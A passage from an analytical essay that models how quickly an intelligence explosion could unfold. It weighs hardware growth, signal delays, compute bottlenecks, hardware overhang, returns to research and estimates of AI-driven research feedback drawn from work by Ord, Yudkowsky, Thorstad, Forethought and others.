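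A hard takeoff that lasted only weeks would have to run almost entirely on existing chips, because the supply of hardware is growing quickly but not that quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. It also reports that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

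Signal delays limit the speed of each mind. A brain event that lasts a millisecond would have to take a microsecond in an emulation running a thousand times as fast. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, so the parts of the emulation's computer would have to sit close together. At a million times human speed, light covers only 30 centimetres per simulated millisecond. A message between data centres 10,000 kilometres apart takes at least a thirtieth of a second, which is about half a minute for a thousandfold emulation. These delays make speeds far above a thousandfold harder to achieve with large computers, but they don't rule out a thousandfold speedup.

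Fast thinkers also have to wait for the rest of the world. If a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting, and everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

A thousandfold speedup of thought makes a project 9.9 times as fast if 10% of its original time was spent waiting, and 91 times as fast if only 1% was. Engineers who test a shortcut on a running emulation may wait very little, since the emulation also runs on fast hardware. Engineers who need to compare the model with living tissue would wait much longer.

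*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates this limit with agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose promising hypotheses more often, but intelligence doesn't shorten the tests. In the model, an agent that chooses the best hypothesis 90% of the time and otherwise guesses can progress at most nine times as fast as one that chooses it 10% of the time. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis took 902 units of time when tests were slow, and 9.4 when each test was a hundred times as fast.

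The ninefold ceiling follows from the model's definition of intelligence, since nobody can choose correctly more than 100% of the time. The model's agents also can't invent a faster test or run a thousand tests at once, as a project with many copies might. The minimum time for a necessary series of tests is a more convincing limit, provided each test depends on the result of the last.

Chip production is slow for the same reason. In the speed explosion that Chalmers described, faster designers halve the time between successive doublings of computing speed, but Hutter points out that factory machines still have to make the hardware. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months of design and six of manufacturing. If only design speeds up, the doublings take 24 months, then 15, then 10.5, and approach six. The pace of improvement would approach four times the original rate, but there would be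 no explosion. Physical limits on computation would matter much later, because today's computers are very far from them.

Ord generalises this into a condition on the whole feedback loop. He defines the generation time as the time from one improvement, through its use in research, to the next. Capability can grow towards infinity by a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Many takeoff equations assume that every improvement helps the researchers immediately, which hides this condition.

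The equation for Shulman's loop rests on the same assumption. If the project in the earlier example can install a better design only once a week, its million emulated researchers need 77 days instead of 66 for the tenfold gain when returns are low, 21 instead of 8.4 when they are medium, and 14 instead of 2.5 when they are high. The delay makes the slowest takeoff only about a sixth longer, but the fastest takes more than five times as long.

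Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating without becoming infinite. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), and A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time and about 24 million after two, but is always finite. Models that use only powers of A exclude this possibility, because any faster-than-exponential growth in them becomes infinite at some date.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a formula for how much the development cycle limits acceleration. His key parameter, R, is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When R is above 1, a small extra gain in capability grows from one cycle to the next, but by at most a factor of R each time, however many researchers take part. With R at 2 and a three-month cycle, an extra gain could grow at most 16-fold in a year. His scenarios use illustrative values, and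 he hasn't measured R for any laboratory.

His model also bears on the dispute between Hanson and Shulman. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, which is too low to sustain acceleration, but each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have an R of 1.1. An industry that shares its ideas could then accelerate even if none of its members could alone, which is closer to Hanson's picture of a takeoff than to Shulman's.

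### Hardware waiting for software

How fast a takeoff goes also depends on how much hardware is available when it starts. Sandberg's post presents the argument that he and Shulman made in their talk. If software is the easier part, developers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford the hardware to run it. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so the takeoff will at first go about as fast as hardware improves. If software is the harder part, it may arrive long after the hardware is good enough, and developers could then run many copies, or very fast ones, almost immediately.

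AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. If the price of computing halves every two years, a budget that once bought enough computing for one human-level mind will buy enough for 32 after ten years and about 1,000 after twenty. Sandberg and Shulman therefore expected a takeoff to be sharper the later it came, and Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

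That last claim is too strong, because a late takeoff could still be smooth if a million copies accomplish little more than a thousand do, or if most of the work consists of waiting. Chip prices might also stop falling, in which case a later arrival would not bring a larger overhang.

An early takeoff by engineered AI could be sharper than they expected, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A developer that can barely afford the training may be able to run a very large number of copies as soon as it finishes. Emulation replaces training with a scan, so the first emulation might need all the hardware its makers could afford to run a single copy, which is closer to the situation Sandberg described.

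The speed of a takeoff from brain emulation could depend on when emulation arrives. By a rough calculation from Schons's figures, simulating a human brain would now cost about $40,000 an hour. If computing prices halved every two years, this would fall to about $20 an hour by 2048, near his optimistic date for a human emulation. An emulation that arrived then would cost about as much as an ordinary worker, so there would be no large overhang to exploit. If it arrived 22 years later, it would cost about one cent an hour and could start a very sharp takeoff.

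Sandberg saw this as a reason to speed up work on scanning and neuroscience, so that emulation would arrive while hardware was still the main limit. He added that if neuroscience were the last obstacle, emulation would have a hardware overhang too. His argument is a good reason to want emulation early, but it doesn't make early emulation more likely.

### Does one improvement pay for the next?

The speed of a takeoff also depends on how hard each new improvement is to find. Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that minds become harder to improve so quickly that no takeoff can occur. He supposes that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, that AI can build a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. The successor can then build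 an AI only 19% more intelligent than itself, and the gains continue to shrink. Intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI.

These numbers follow only if each generation spends the same amount of time on its design and starts from nothing. Twice the intelligence then does twice the work, and with squared difficulty, twice the work buys a factor of √2, or 1.41. If each AI instead adds to the work already done, there is no ceiling. Let W be the total work so far, so that intelligence is I = √W, and let work accumulate at the rate dW/dt = I. Then

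dI/dt = (1/(2√W)) × √W = 1/2

With squared difficulty, intelligence keeps rising by the same amount each year, which is the low-returns case of Shulman's loop. So Naam is right that squared difficulty prevents a runaway, but a fast start could still produce a large gain.

His exponent also comes from an analogy. The fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules need computing time that grows with the square of the problem's size, and he assumes that designing intelligence may be similar, though nobody has shown that it is.

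His evidence from industry is better. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and, he guesses, millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next generation. Yet the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant, so feedback alone doesn't guarantee acceleration. But faster processors never made Intel's engineers think faster or produced more of them, whereas researchers who are themselves software could use faster processors to think faster and increase their numbers. Chan and colleagues make this distinction when they say that AI may differ from earlier technologies in how much it contributes to producing its successor.

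In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what return an AI gets on the mental work it puts into improving itself. He compares this return with k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. The reaction keeps growing if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

He describes a "fizzle", in which returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. A million units of work would yield about 14 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would add almost nothing. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. In an "explosion", k is well above 1, and one system rewrites its software or obtains more hardware without waiting for new factories.

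Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for an intelligence explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence may not require exponentially more effort. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Better brains also don't make natural selection better at designing brains, so we can't infer from fossils how strongly an AI's gains would feed back into its own design.

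He also argues that people have never been able to use scientific progress to make their brains larger or faster, so past growth lacked a feedback loop that software minds would have. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that extend past growth, but it doesn't give a value for k.

Ord's account of the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, shows that even an exact value of k, the strength of the feedback, would not be enough to determine the speed. The reactor's k was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled after about 1,155 rounds of fission. Because a few neutrons emerged late, each round took about a tenth of a second on average, and doubling took two minutes. With the same k but no late neutrons, the average length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, would have been about a thousand times shorter, and the reactor's output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

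The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that such arguments leave the case for explosive growth much too weak. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that its leading philosophical defenders have not overcome the case for scepticism. In the abstract of a 2022 working paper with the same title, he called the assumptions "implausible".

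The later word is easier to defend, because a critic can show that evidence is missing without showing that the assumptions are false. The fossil record offers little support for an explosion of machine intelligence, though chemistry does little to rule one out. But Thorstad's conclusion has less force against Shulman's floor, because a million competent emulations could speed up research even if none of them ever became more intelligent than the person scanned.

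### Models of a software-driven takeoff

Recent models of engineered AI use data, mostly about software, instead of these analogies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a takeoff in which AI systems find better algorithms, training methods and data while using existing hardware, so the takeoff wouldn't have to wait for new chips.

The key parameter in Chan and colleagues' analysis is r, the returns to research effort, which Davidson and Houlden also used. Progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. In Jones's equation, r is λ divided by β. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's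 pace would take about five weeks.

These are estimates of how much software improved as research effort grew. They don't show what would happen if the number of researchers suddenly grew a thousandfold while computing power stayed the same. Researchers need computing power for experiments, so a shortage of it could limit progress no matter how many researchers there were.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with a formula that combines research labour, L, and computing power, K:

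Y = [0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. With ρ at −0.2 and computing power (K) fixed at 1, a thousand times as much labour raises output about tenfold, and a million times as much raises it about 24-fold. Even infinite labour can't raise it more than 32-fold. A 32-fold increase in the pace of research would still be dramatic, so this kind of bottleneck limits a takeoff but doesn't prevent it.

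The true value of ρ might be much lower. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. It does so easily in their baseline model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second model is right, a million extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more computers. The data support both results, and which is right depends on whether small experiments can be used to predict what will work in large systems.

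Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without more people or computers. In the loop they describe, more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. They measure each of these three links by an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

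They put the first elasticity at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate the second elasticity at 6.5 on their scale. The third must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

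Cunningham and colleagues know least about the third link. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. The productivity gain is then about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

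This result is sensitive to estimates that vary widely in the paper's own survey of the evidence. By one estimate, algorithms improve tenfold each year rather than threefold. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times rather than four. The table shows the strength of the loop under different combinations of these estimates, assuming research effort still triples each year.

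| Productivity gain over 16 points | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the last combination passes the threshold, and it relies on a productivity figure that Cunningham and colleagues call very likely too high. A gain in engineers' productivity also overstates the gain in total research effort, since that effort includes computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point of capability to add more than the last, so an average over 16 points may understate the current strength of the loop.

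Even a feedback loop stronger than 1 might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training depends on two kinds of algorithm that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that one came to need no computing power, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI could get much better at speeding up its own training while hospitals and building sites changed slowly.

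Companies can add to the feedback by spending revenue on more computers and data, so a software loop that is too weak on its own might still be part of a wider acceleration. Such an acceleration resembles Hanson's growing economy more than Shulman's sudden lead. It would be slower, because companies have to sell products and build data centres before the extra hardware can help.

The evidence that AI is taking over research tasks is stronger than the evidence that research as a whole has become much faster. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 1% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, as it noted in its September post on the pace of AI development.

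If the automated 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast. Automating 50% would double the pace, and automating 90% would make it ten times as fast. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the actual gain could be larger, but AI mistakes and the time people spend checking for them could make it smaller. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

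No comparable measurements exist for emulation. Researchers can't estimate r for making human emulations cheaper until they have one to improve, and the field has far fewer people than AI. For now, Tyler's reply to the fifth reason is a good one, because forecasters can learn more about takeoff speed from existing AI systems than from emulation. But today's AI laboratories are adding computing power, hiring people and improving their models all at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Hanson and Shulman's thought experiment isolates one of these changes by supposing that researchers become more numerous or faster but no more intelligent.
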